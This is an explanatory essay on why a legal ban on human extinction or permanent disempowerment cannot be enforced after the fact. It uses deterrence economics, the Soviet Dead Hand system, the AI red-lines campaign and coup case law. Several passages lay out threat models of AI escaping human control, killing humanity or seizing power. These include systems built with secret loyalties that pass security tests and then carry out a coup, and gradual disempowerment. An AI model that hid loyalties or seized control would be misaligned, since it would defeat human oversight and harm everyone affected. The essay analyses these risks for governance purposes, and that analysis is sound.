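# Why a ban on human extinction cannot be enforced after the fact

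## What enforcing a prohibition involves

An outcome ban is a legal rule that forbids causing a stated result by any means. The law of murder contains one, since it forbids killing a person on purpose, whether with poison or a knife. "No one may cause human extinction" would be another. A parliament could easily pass such a rule, but whether it would change what anyone does depends on enforcement, which is everything that officials, courts and victims can do about a person who has broken a rule or is about to break it.

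Such a ban might cover two outcomes that are central to debates about the largest risks to humanity. Human extinction is the death of every human being. Permanent disempowerment is a state in which people survive but humanity as a whole has irreversibly lost the power to decide its future. An occupied country or a dictatorship would not qualify, because occupiers leave, dictators die, and people elsewhere still govern themselves. Debates about extinction have long included nuclear war and engineered pandemics. More recently, much of the worry has been about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that escaped human control might cause either outcome.

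### Four steps after the harm

Much of the law works ex post, after the harm has occurred. Suppose a chemical company stores solvent in a substandard tank, and the tank ruptures and spills into a river. Enforcement then takes four steps. First, someone has to detect the violation, perhaps because an angler reports dead fish and an inspector tests the water. Second, investigators have to attribute it, which can be difficult when five plants upstream use the same solvent. Third, a court or an agency has to sanction the violator by fining the company or imprisoning its managers. Fourth, someone has to reverse or repair the harm by cleaning and restocking the river and compensating the people who fished there for a living.

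In *Law, public enforcement of*, the economists Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey the theory of detecting, identifying and sanctioning violators. Public agents such as inspectors, tax auditors, police and prosecutors often do this work, but the state does not always have to. When victims know who harmed them, a right to sue for damages gives them a reason to bring that information to court, which may explain why accident and contract law rely mostly on private suits. When victims do not know, as with most crimes and much pollution, the state has to investigate. Repair belongs largely to private law, where a single payment from the injurer to the victim can both sanction the injurer and compensate the victim.

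Enforcement assumes that some people and institutions have survived the violation: a witness, an investigator, a court whose orders the violator cannot ignore, and somebody or something to restore. In ordinary cases they have. A murder removes the best witness and the person with the strongest claim to redress, but neighbours, detectives, a court and usually a family remain. They can still find the killer and punish the crime, and the family can sue for its own loss.

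### How the threat of a penalty deters

A penalty after the harm comes too late for the victim. Much of its value is as a threat that may deter people from committing the act. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out the basic calculation in 1789, and the economist Gary Becker revived the subject in 1968. Suppose an act causes harm *h*, and the authorities catch and punish whoever commits it with probability *p*. If *p* is fixed, the optimal fine is *h/p*. The expected fine is then *p* × *h/p* = *h*, so a person has a reason to commit the act only if their gain exceeds the harm.

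Suppose a firm can illegally dump a load of waste, causing $10,000 of harm. Inspectors notice half of all dumping and trace half of what they notice to the firm responsible, so *p*, the probability of a fine, is one in four. The optimal fine is $40,000, which makes the expected fine $10,000, equal to the harm. A firm that would save $8,000 by dumping does better to obey the law. A firm that would save $15,000 dumps the waste and risks the fine, and the theory counts that as the right result because the gain exceeds the harm. The fine works like a price. Nobody who wants to forbid human extinction means to set a price on it, but the difference between a ban and a price has little practical effect there, because no company's gain could exceed the loss of everyone.

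The formula also implies that a more severe punishment can make up for a less certain one, and vice versa. A $100,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of punishment gives the same expected fine of $10,000 and needs fewer inspectors. Becker concluded that a state which can choose *p* should set the fine as high as possible and save on detection. This conclusion holds for risk-neutral people, and only up to the largest fine a violator can pay. Beyond that, the state can turn to prison, which costs far more to impose.

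Polinsky and Shavell explain that courts weaken deterrence both when they acquit the guilty and when they convict the innocent. If courts wrongly acquit one guilty firm in ten and wrongly convict one innocent firm in ten, and a law-abiding firm is as likely as a dumper to end up in court, the expected fine for dumping falls from $10,000 to $9,000, while the expected fine for obeying the law rises from zero to $1,000. A firm's incentive to comply is the difference between the two, so poor attribution has reduced it from $10,000 to $8,000.

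### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

The authorities can act before any harm occurs. Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who acts and when. His fuller account, in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), distinguishes three times at which the law can intervene.

Officials can enforce a prohibition through prevention, which means acting before anyone violates it. They can fence in a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it, refuse a nuclear plant permission to operate, or use force to stop one person from shooting another.

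They can also penalize a dangerous act without waiting to see whether it causes harm. This is called an act-based sanction. A hotel that operates without the sprinklers that safety rules require pays a fine even if no fire breaks out, and a person who shoots at somebody and misses has still committed a crime.

A harm-based sanction applies only if harm has occurred. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligent injury, works this way. So does part of criminal law, since a gunman who kills receives a heavier sentence than one who tries and fails.

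Prevention and act-based sanctions both apply ex ante, before the harm occurs, but they work differently. A fence keeps out everyone, including people who do not care about fines. The sprinkler rule relies on a threat, as a murder sentence does, so it does not deter an owner who expects to escape the penalty or thinks the risk is worth taking.

The scheme assumes that a person chooses a single act, but Shavell acknowledges that real conduct comes in stages, as when someone brandishes a gun and then fires it. A police officer who seizes the gun at the first stage is reacting to one act to prevent another. Most proposals for preventing a catastrophe work the same way, because officials seldom have grounds to step in until somebody has done something that looks dangerous.

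### Choosing when to intervene

Shavell judges each method by the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm done and the cost of enforcement. Three considerations affect when enforcement should happen.

Whether to intervene before or after harm occurs depends partly on who knows more about the danger. If officials know less than the people they regulate, later intervention has the advantage. Officials who cannot tell how likely somebody is to step on an exposed live wire have no good basis for fining whoever left it there. Once somebody has stepped on it, the injury is evidence of the danger, and officials can base the penalty on how severe it is. Similarly, if officials cannot tell in advance which gun carriers will threaten somebody, that favours penalising people who brandish guns over banning everyone from carrying them. When officials know more, earlier intervention has the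 advantage. If a regulator has learned that an insecticide causes cancer and its users have not, the threat of a later penalty will not change what the users do, and the regulator may do better to ban the product. Telling the users would also work, where that is possible and cheap.

Another consideration is whether sanctions can work. A sanction deters little if the authorities are unlikely to catch the violator, or if the violator cannot pay enough for the penalty to matter. Somebody who pollutes a reservoir at night is hard to catch, so a fence protects the water better than a fine would. If a company could do enormous damage but owns very little, a court order that stops its activity may be the only effective tool. Act-based sanctions, which punish a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm, fall between prevention and penalties for harm done. When harm is only a possibility, the expected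 harm is smaller than the harm itself, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter the act.

The last consideration is administrative cost. A fence around a reservoir costs less than a ring of police officers. On the roads, prevention is the more expensive option. The state could prevent bad driving by putting an officer in every car, but that would be far too expensive, so it uses fines. Harm-based sanctions save money because most dangerous acts cause no harm and the authorities can ignore those. Yet an act can be easier to observe than its result. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, inspecting the tanks on an oil shipper's vessels may be simpler than finding out which vessel leaked.

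None of these considerations outranks the others in principle, and for advanced AI they conflict. Companies that build AI systems know more about them than regulators do, which by Shavell's reasoning favours penalising whoever caused harm after it occurs. But this approach makes sense only if the violator can still be penalised then. If not, regulators have to overcome their lack of knowledge in some other way, for instance by making companies disclose what they know.

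### The campaign for an enforceable agreement

Scientists, politicians and advocacy groups have asked governments for enforceable rules against irreversible harm from AI. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

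The red lines would prohibit particular uses and behaviours of AI systems, so they are not strictly outcome bans. The organisers leave the exact list to scientists and diplomats. Their enforcement plan has three layers: a treaty; national regulators that license and audit advanced systems and punish violations; and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that verifies compliance. In Shavell's terms, a licence is prevention and a penalty for crossing a red line is an act-based sanction, so both can apply before a catastrophe occurs.

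*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website in support of the campaign, states that liability, fines and criminal penalties may deal with some harms but cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. It concludes that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the limits. The case for acting early depends on the claim about deterrence, but the essay does not argue for it.

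As of early December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign asked for, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The organisers had hoped that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce clear and verifiable red lines, and that by the end of the year a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states would open the way to treaty negotiations. The Geneva meeting took place, and according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it was the first time all UN members had met specifically to discuss governing AI.

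Governments came closest to the campaign's aims in September, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Companies from the first two lead the field. More governments joined within days. CeSIA and The Future Society welcomed the call and kept pressing for talks. Their joint *Statement on RSI 2026* with AI Safety Connect (2026) urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. It noted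 that AI companies still set, measure and judge their own limits.

A second declaration followed on 9 November, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. France and five other countries signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. But the declaration set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

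Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports a one-year timetable, which would end in late November 2027, almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council that the work would require states to agree on common baselines for the most capable systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards needed against those risks.

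## Why enforcement fails after extinction

The case against enforcing a ban on extinction after the fact rests on a short argument:

1. Enforcing a ban after the harm means detecting the violation, attributing it, sanctioning the violator and repairing the damage.
2. Each of those steps takes at least one living person.
3. After human extinction, nobody is alive.
4. Therefore nobody can enforce a ban on extinction once someone has violated it.
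5. A penalty deters people only if they think someone might impose it.
6. Therefore a penalty for causing extinction deters nobody who accepts the argument so far.

Extinction by definition leaves nobody alive, so a ban on it cannot be enforced afterwards if every step of enforcement requires a living person. That requirement is the premise most open to doubt. Some steps fail for logical reasons that follow from the meaning of the words, and no invention could change that. Others fail for practical reasons, which a good enough machine might overcome.

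### What fails at each step

It is logically impossible for a person to detect a completed human extinction, because the ban is not broken until the last person dies. An instrument could still record the event. A solar-powered seismometer, for example, might run for years after the people who installed it had died, but nobody would be alive to read its output.

A slow extinction, however, might leave people time to punish whoever caused it. Suppose someone released a pathogen that made everyone infertile. Humanity would have roughly a century to find, try and imprison the culprit. Nobody would have violated the outcome ban until the last person died, but prosecutors could use other laws against releasing the pathogen. The argument is therefore strongest for a fast extinction, such as one in which an AI system killed everyone within days.

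Attribution could fail even if the evidence survived, because no investigator would be left to read the server logs or laboratory notebooks that might identify the person responsible. This failure is more practical than logical, since an automatic system could do part of the investigation, for instance by matching a pathogen's genome to a laboratory's records. Even a correct identification would be useless unless someone could act on it.

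A sanction requires someone to impose it and a violator to bear it. After extinction, any human violator would be dead, as would the managers and shareholders of any company involved, so even a machine left to enforce the ban could not fine or imprison them. An AI violator might survive, but no people would remain to sanction it. This is a practical failure, because people could in principle have left that task to another machine.

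Enforcement after extinction fails for practical rather than legal reasons, so a better-drafted statute would not help. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines lawsuits by people who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Johnson observes that if it did, there would be no legal problem with suing CERN for damages, "though the practical problem is plain".

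Repair fails for both logical and practical reasons. Compensation is logically impossible when nobody is left to receive it. Bringing back the dead is far beyond any known technology. Machines might one day restart the species by thawing stored embryos and raising the children, but this would not bring back the victims.

### Why a larger penalty does not help

The usual remedy for an uncertain penalty is to increase it. An example from Shavell shows how easily this can fail, even when the courts survive. In it, a person gains 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the gain, so the law should discourage the act.

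If the state waits for the harm, it can take at most everything the person owns, and only in the one case in ten where harm occurs. A person with assets of 500 then faces an expected loss of 50, which equals the gain from the act, so anyone poorer does better to go ahead. If the state instead penalises the act itself every time, it can set the sanction at 100, the expected harm. A person who owns only 50 cannot pay the full sanction, but the certain loss of 50 still cancels the gain.

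If the gain is *g* and the chance of harm is *q*, a harm-based sanction works only on an actor with assets of at least *g/q*, while an act-based sanction works on one with assets of *g*. The gap widens as the harm becomes less likely. If a company expected to gain $1 billion from a project with a 1% chance of catastrophe, a penalty for the catastrophe would outweigh the gain only if the company had at least $100 billion in assets. An act-based penalty would work if it had $1 billion.

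These figures assume that courts always punish whoever causes the harm. If they do so only with probability *p*, the assets needed rise to *g/(q × p)*, and the optimal fine rises to *h/p*, the harm divided by the chance of punishment. The numbers for Shavell's act are as follows.

| Chance of punishment once harm has occurred | Optimal fine | Assets needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1,000 | 500 |
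| 1 in 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Zero | No value | No amount is enough |

Extinction belongs in the last row, because the chance of punishment afterward is zero. *h* cannot be divided by zero to set a fine, and the expected fine is zero whatever its size. Becker's method of making up for a low chance of punishment with a harsher penalty works in theory even when the chance is one in a billion, but not when it is zero. A parliament could punish extinction with a trillion-dollar fine, life imprisonment or death, and the threat would have no more effect than that of a small fine.

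An act-based sanction avoids this problem because a court can impose it for the dangerous act itself, before extinction happens. If the state can recognise the act in time, Shavell's actor with assets of 50 has the same reason to hold back whether the act could ruin a factory or end humanity.

### Does extinction punish its author?

One objection is that whoever causes extinction dies with everyone else. A court could not impose a much worse penalty, and this one is certain and requires no investigation or trial.

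People who decide to risk human extinction also risk their own lives, but that danger exists with or without a law. If the danger is enough to restrain them, the ban is unnecessary, and if it isn't, a legal penalty that nobody can impose won't restrain them either. The important comparison is between the loss to the people who make the decision and the loss to everybody.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 insiders who share in its decisions and profits, and each values their own life at $10 million. They are considering a project that would bring them $1 billion, or $1 million each, but has a 1% risk of causing extinction. Their lives are worth $10 billion to them in total, so their expected loss is $100 million, or $100,000 each. Their expected net gain is $900 million, so they proceed.

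If all eight billion people value their lives at the same rate, the expected loss to humanity is $800 trillion, and the insiders bear one eight-millionth of it. They would stop only if they thought the risk was above 10%, whereas someone who counted every life equally would refuse the same $1 billion at any risk above one in 80 million. The calculation leaves out people who would have been born later, so it understates the gap for anyone who thinks those lives count.

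Most people also care about somebody other than themselves. If each insider valued the lives of nine relatives as highly as their own, each insider's expected loss would be $1 million and they would only break even. Affection for family therefore provides some of the deterrence that the law cannot. Insiders would have to care about a great many strangers as well before their decision matched the interests of humanity.

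The risk of dying in a disaster also gives the insiders no reason to prefer one that kills fewer other people. Polinsky and Shavell explain that penalties should usually rise with the harm, so that someone who is going to commit an offence still has a reason to choose a lesser one, which economists call marginal deterrence. A kidnapper who faces the same sentence whether or not he kills his victim has less reason to spare the victim. Insiders who die in a disaster lose one life each whether it kills a thousand people or eight billion, so self-interest gives them no reason to pay for a safeguard that would only limit the damage to others.

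The gain can also be a longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people should develop AI far more capable than humans, judging only by the interests of those already alive. Bostrom compares the project to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everybody now living will die without it. In Bostrom's models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. By a rough calculation, somebody who has 40 years left to live, and expects 400 if the project succeeds, gains expected years of life at any risk of death below 90%. Bostrom's models are more careful and allow for people valuing distant years less, but they also treat death as something that success might postpone.

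The Effective Altruism Forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, could be a rational gamble for humanity even at a risk of a few per cent. It also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. If so, an actor's genuine fear of death can be a reason to go ahead.

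In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls such arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more influence than almost anybody on whether Haggstrom lives to 65. Even if Bostrom is right about the average person, only a tiny fraction of the people who bear the risk choose it.

These calculations also assume that the people involved know the risk. If the insiders in the illustration put it at one in 10,000 when it is actually one in 100, they expect to lose $1 million between them instead of $100 million. Someone who sees no risk expects to lose nothing. CERN's physicists did not believe that their collider would destroy the Earth, so the prospect of dying gave them no reason to leave it off. They were right, but people who wrongly believe they are safe are just as hard to deter.

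Others may accept that there is a risk but expect to survive it. The owner of a well-stocked bunker might think that a pandemic would kill only the people outside. Humanity would not go extinct if the owner were right, but even a mistaken belief in survival removes the deterrent.

Some people know the risk, expect to share it, and go ahead anyway. In October 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% while raising billions of dollars for his own AI company, xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). When he presented xAI's Grok 4 the following July, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025). A remark at a product launch is weak evidence of anyone's motives, and AI could go bad without killing everyone, but the danger to himself did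 not stop Musk from building it.

People who want to die and take others with them are the extreme case. The threat of death or prison cannot deter them. Only prevention works, such as keeping the pathogen or the weapon out of their reach.

### Posthumous punishment

A legislature might try to arrange a punishment in advance that nobody would need to be alive to carry out. Laws have long imposed penalties that outlast the offender. English law once confiscated traitors' estates, so a man who was ready to die for his cause still had to consider his children's inheritance. After extinction, there would be no children to disinherit and nobody to remember the offender with contempt.

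Punishment after extinction can deter people, if at all, only through what they believe before they act. Religious belief is the clearest example. Someone who expects God to judge them after death may hold back from a crime that no court could punish, whether or not the belief is true.

Military planners have considered how to punish an enemy after their own deaths. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a "Doomsday Machine". For about $10 billion, the United States would bury a device that could destroy all human life and connect it to sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, a computer would set off the device. Nobody would have to decide to retaliate, so a Soviet leader could not hope that the Americans would be too afraid to do it.

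Kahn then extended the idea to lesser offences. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing everything the Soviets must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. In theory this solves the enforcement problem, since detection and punishment are both automatic. Kahn thought it would fail almost at once, because the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would conflict, since each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

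Kahn's main objection to a Doomsday Machine was that somebody must still consider what happens if deterrence fails. The machine would kill too many people, too automatically. A paper from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped to found, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. A Doomsday Machine might have the first four, but a coding error could set it off and nobody could call it back.

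The machine is also a poor way to enforce a ban on extinction because it works by threatening people who would otherwise survive their attack. Someone whose act kills everyone has nothing more to lose if the machine goes off afterward. To affect that person's decision, it would have to go off earlier, such as when a laboratory starts a forbidden experiment, and it would then cause the extinction that the ban was supposed to prevent.

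The Soviet Union built a system for retaliating after its leaders were dead. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes the system, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped develop it. Known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, it came into service in 1985. An official had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked seismic, radiation and pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it found explosions and the links had failed, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person could launch command missiles, which would fly over the country and radio orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

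Perimeter shows that punishment can be arranged to outlast a government, but it still relied on a living person in the bunker and an enemy who had something to lose. Even then, retaliation was uncertain. Yarynich told Thompson he did not know whether he would have launched. The Soviet Union would already have been in ruins, and destroying the United States would not have saved anyone. An Arms Control Wonk (2017) essay on the strategist Thomas Schelling points out that vengeance alone is a powerful motive, so a threat to answer a nuclear attack is believable, but after extinction nobody would be left to want revenge.

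The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it probably wasn't meant to frighten the Americans. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the Reagan presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it. According to Yarynich and another former official, the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. If they were confident that somebody would strike back after their deaths, they could wait to find out whether a warning was false instead of launching at once. Perimeter could influence them because they knew about it. The United States, by contrast, told the Soviets about its own backup, a fleet of airborne command posts that kept an aircraft in the sky at all times for three decades.

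Automatic or nearly automatic punishment can also cause the disaster it is meant to deter. RAND lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to accidental nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) notes that Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, had safeguards, but warns that such a system could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust.

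A less violent scheme would make companies deposit a bond before they started anything dangerous, and forfeit it if the project caused extinction. The threat of forfeiture would not deter them, because a company would lose the money only if everyone were dead. The deposit would still cost the company whatever the money could have earned in the meantime. At 5% a year, a $10 billion bond held for two years would cost about $1 billion, enough to cancel the gain in the earlier illustration. But the company would pay that cost whether its project was safe or reckless, unless regulators set the size of the bond according to the risk. The bond would therefore work as a fee for a dangerous activity, which the law can charge without mentioning extinction.

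Compulsory insurance has a similar effect. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that the expectation of liability shapes a company's decisions more than the award itself does. Weil, a law professor, would require AI companies to buy liability insurance that increases with the dangerous abilities of their systems, so that they start paying for the risk as soon as they deploy them. An insurer might also be more cautious than its customer, but it will never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk. Because courts could not enforce an award after such a catastrophe, Weil proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become one. The economist Robin Hanson also proposes this in *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias.

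The remaining possibility is an enforcer who survives somewhere else. If people lived on Mars, they could hold a trial for the destruction of everyone on Earth. But humanity would not be extinct, so the trial would be for a different offence. The defendants would also have to be on Mars or own something there. Without a human colony, only machines could enforce the ban. A network of AI systems instructed to disable whichever system had killed humanity might deter an AI system that knew about the network and cared about its own survival. It would not deter that system's human developers. People would also have had to trust the network with enough power to overcome a system that had defeated everyone else, which would itself be a considerable danger.

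A state could bluff by threatening to punish people after extinction, but anybody can work out that no official would be left to carry out the threat.

### When some people survive

If a catastrophe leaves survivors, the chance of punishment is no longer zero. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable", meaning that nobody could sue for them or nobody could collect the damages. He includes extinction and any disaster that stops the legal system from working, but also much smaller disasters. If a company killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt it, no plausible insurance policy would cover them, and most victims' families would get little.

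In that last case, courts still function. At $10 million a life, the damages would come to $10 trillion, which is more than the violator owns, as in Shavell's example. Courts could still imprison the managers and order the company to stop what it was doing. The punishment would also show other companies that the threat of punishment was real, but after extinction there would be no companies left to warn.

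Survivors may be able to rebuild a collapsed legal system. The Allies tried German leaders at Nuremberg after the German state had fallen, for crimes that no German court would have punished while those leaders were in power. People planning something dangerous cannot rule out a similar trial. If they think there is a one in 20 chance that courts will return and convict them, a fine in Shavell's example would have to put assets of 10,000 at risk, instead of 500, to cancel a gain of 50. Such a small chance of punishment is a weak deterrent, but a heavier penalty would still strengthen it. Delay weakens it further, because people tend to care less about more distant punishments.

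A ban on extinction may be almost as hard to enforce after the worst survivable catastrophes as after extinction itself. If 99.9% of humanity died, about eight million people would remain, fewer than now live in London, scattered across the world. The culprits would probably be among the dead, and the survivors would have more urgent needs than a trial. Even a larger number of survivors could not hold a trial if they could no longer force anyone to answer to a court.

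## Why enforcement fails after permanent disempowerment

After permanent disempowerment, the people needed for enforcement are still alive. Victims can complain, witnesses can testify, and judges may still hold court, but they have no way to make whoever now holds power obey them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add to the definition that humanity must have lost every realistic means of regaining its influence. People might remain prosperous throughout. Letting AI systems make important decisions is only delegation if people can still overrule the systems, replace them or reform the institutions that use them.

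A court that can punish the people in power is a realistic means of restoring human control. If humanity still had such a court, it would not be permanently disempowered. So when the violator holds power, enforcement fails by definition, whatever technology the survivors have.

### What is left of each step

Suppose a general uses autonomous weapons to take control of every government on Earth. Detection is easy because everybody knows it has happened. Attribution is also easy, since the general may announce it on television. A judge could even hold a trial and sign an arrest warrant, but the police who would have to serve it now answer to the general. Some repair is conceivable, because living victims can receive money or get their property back. But their main loss is the power to govern themselves, which only the general can return, and if the disempowerment is permanent, that never happens.

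The violator might also be somebody who no longer holds power. Suppose engineers release an AI system that takes control from everyone, including them. If the system let human courts keep trying human crimes, a court could imprison the engineers, and the prospect of prison might deter a few of them beforehand. But the court could operate only as long as the system allowed it, and it could not punish the system or restore what people had lost.

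### A sudden seizure of power

Coups have always needed many people, including soldiers to occupy the broadcasting station and officials to keep the ministries running. Any of them may refuse or warn the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. It describes three routes, which weaken enforcement in different ways.

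A political or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. This would mainly make sanctions unenforceable, because a court relies on other people to carry out its orders. Those people include members of the security services who may side with the court against their commander, and a robot army built to obey one person would have no such members.

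The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people will use. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Detection would be useful only before the coup, but until then the evidence is hidden inside a system that seems to work properly. Investigators may find it afterwards, but the robots will not obey them.

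The third route is exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Outsiders may not know what the system can do, which makes a plot harder to detect. They also have nothing comparable to resist with, so they may be unable to impose a sanction even if they discover the plot in time.

Permanent disempowerment would require someone to seize power over the whole world, not just one country, and then survive everything that usually brings rulers down. AI could remove some of those dangers, such as mutinies and general strikes, but a human ruler would still grow old and quarrel with possible successors. It is therefore much easier to see how AI could help someone seize power than how it could make that power permanent.

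### A gradual loss with no violating act

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep some of the population on their side.

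If AI systems do the work more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. Companies replace their staff because their competitors are doing so. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, and may then need their citizens' consent less, as some oil-rich states do. Automated police and armies cannot refuse an order, and better surveillance lets a state stop a protest before it grows. Elections might continue but decide less and less. All of this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

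An outcome ban would be very hard to apply to such a process, first because the harm would be hard to detect. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. A court looking for an injury would find that their incomes had risen. The paper proposes measurements such as AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. It leaves open where the tipping points lie, so a prosecutor could show a trend but not the date of an offence.

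Attribution is even harder, because each handover of a decision to AI can look reasonable and stay well controlled. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, excludes such effects because they do not come from any single attributable failure.

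Suppose 10,000 companies and public agencies each hand over a ten-thousandth of the important decisions. Any one of them could truthfully tell a court that the result would have been the same without it. Courts have occasionally handled similar problems by dividing liability among the makers of a harmful drug according to market share. But those drug makers had sold a defective product, and an agency that automates its permit office may have broken no rule.

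The courts might also have changed by the time anyone tried to impose a sanction. If AI systems draft the laws, interpret them and advise the judges, people may be unable to use the legal system without AI help. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls this danger "legal disempowerment" and predicts that highly capable AI agents will make and enforce law as well as be subject to it. Human judges might still sign the judgments but be unable to tell whether they were right.

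Attempts to repair the damage can make it worse. If people lose their wages, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and distribute the money. This would reduce poverty, but it would also give the government a new source of power over citizens, because they would rely on it for income and it would no longer need their taxes.

Some scholars doubt the scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. If progress stalled, or if an early failure alarmed voters, legislatures and courts could respond while they still had power. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but expect companies that profit from automation to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Their case rests on economic reasoning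 and historical comparisons, and nobody has measured how close any society is to the point of no return. Even if the scenario is unlikely, a ban that covers it would face the same enforcement problems.

### What courts do after a coup

Judges have often had to decide whether people who seized power by force broke the law. Tayyab Mahmud's *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* (1994) examines such cases in former colonies. None of the cases involved permanent disempowerment, but they show what a court can do when the accused controls the army.

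| Case | Who held power when the court ruled | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Dosso, Pakistan, 1958 | The leaders of the coup | The coup had created valid law |
| Lakanmi, Nigeria, 1970 | A military government | Against the government, which overrode the ruling by decree |
| Asma Jilani, Pakistan, 1972 | An elected government | The previous military ruler had taken power illegally |
| Liasi, Cyprus, 1975 | The lawful government, after an eight-day coup | The coup had no legal validity |
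| Bhutto, Pakistan, 1977 | A military government | Necessity justified the takeover |
| Banda, Bophuthatswana, 1989 | The government that the coup had tried to remove | The plotters could stand trial for treason |

In *State v Dosso* (1958), the Supreme Court of Pakistan had to decide which constitution applied to two men whom a council of elders had found guilty of murder under a frontier regulation. President Iskander Mirza had abolished the old constitution that October and declared martial law. The court relied on the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that a successful revolution replaces the basic norm from which a country's other laws take their validity. It treated the revolution as a source of law and judged the new rules by the new order instead of by the constitution Mirza had broken. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, the judges heard the case on the sixth day after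 the coup. General Ayub Khan removed Mirza and sent him into exile the day after they gave judgment.

Ayub Khan ruled until 1969, when mass civil disobedience led him to resign and hand power to the army under General Yahya Khan. Yahya's government refused to accept the result of the 1970 election. Pakistan lost its eastern half in the civil war that followed, and in December 1971 the government gave way to the party that had won the election in what remained of the country. Only then, in *Asma Jilani v Government of Punjab* (1972), did the Supreme Court overrule Dosso and declare that Yahya had usurped power. The judges held that Kelsen had described how legal systems change and had not given courts a rule for deciding cases. They also objected that the judge chiefly responsible for the Dosso judgment had helped to draft the martial law order at issue.

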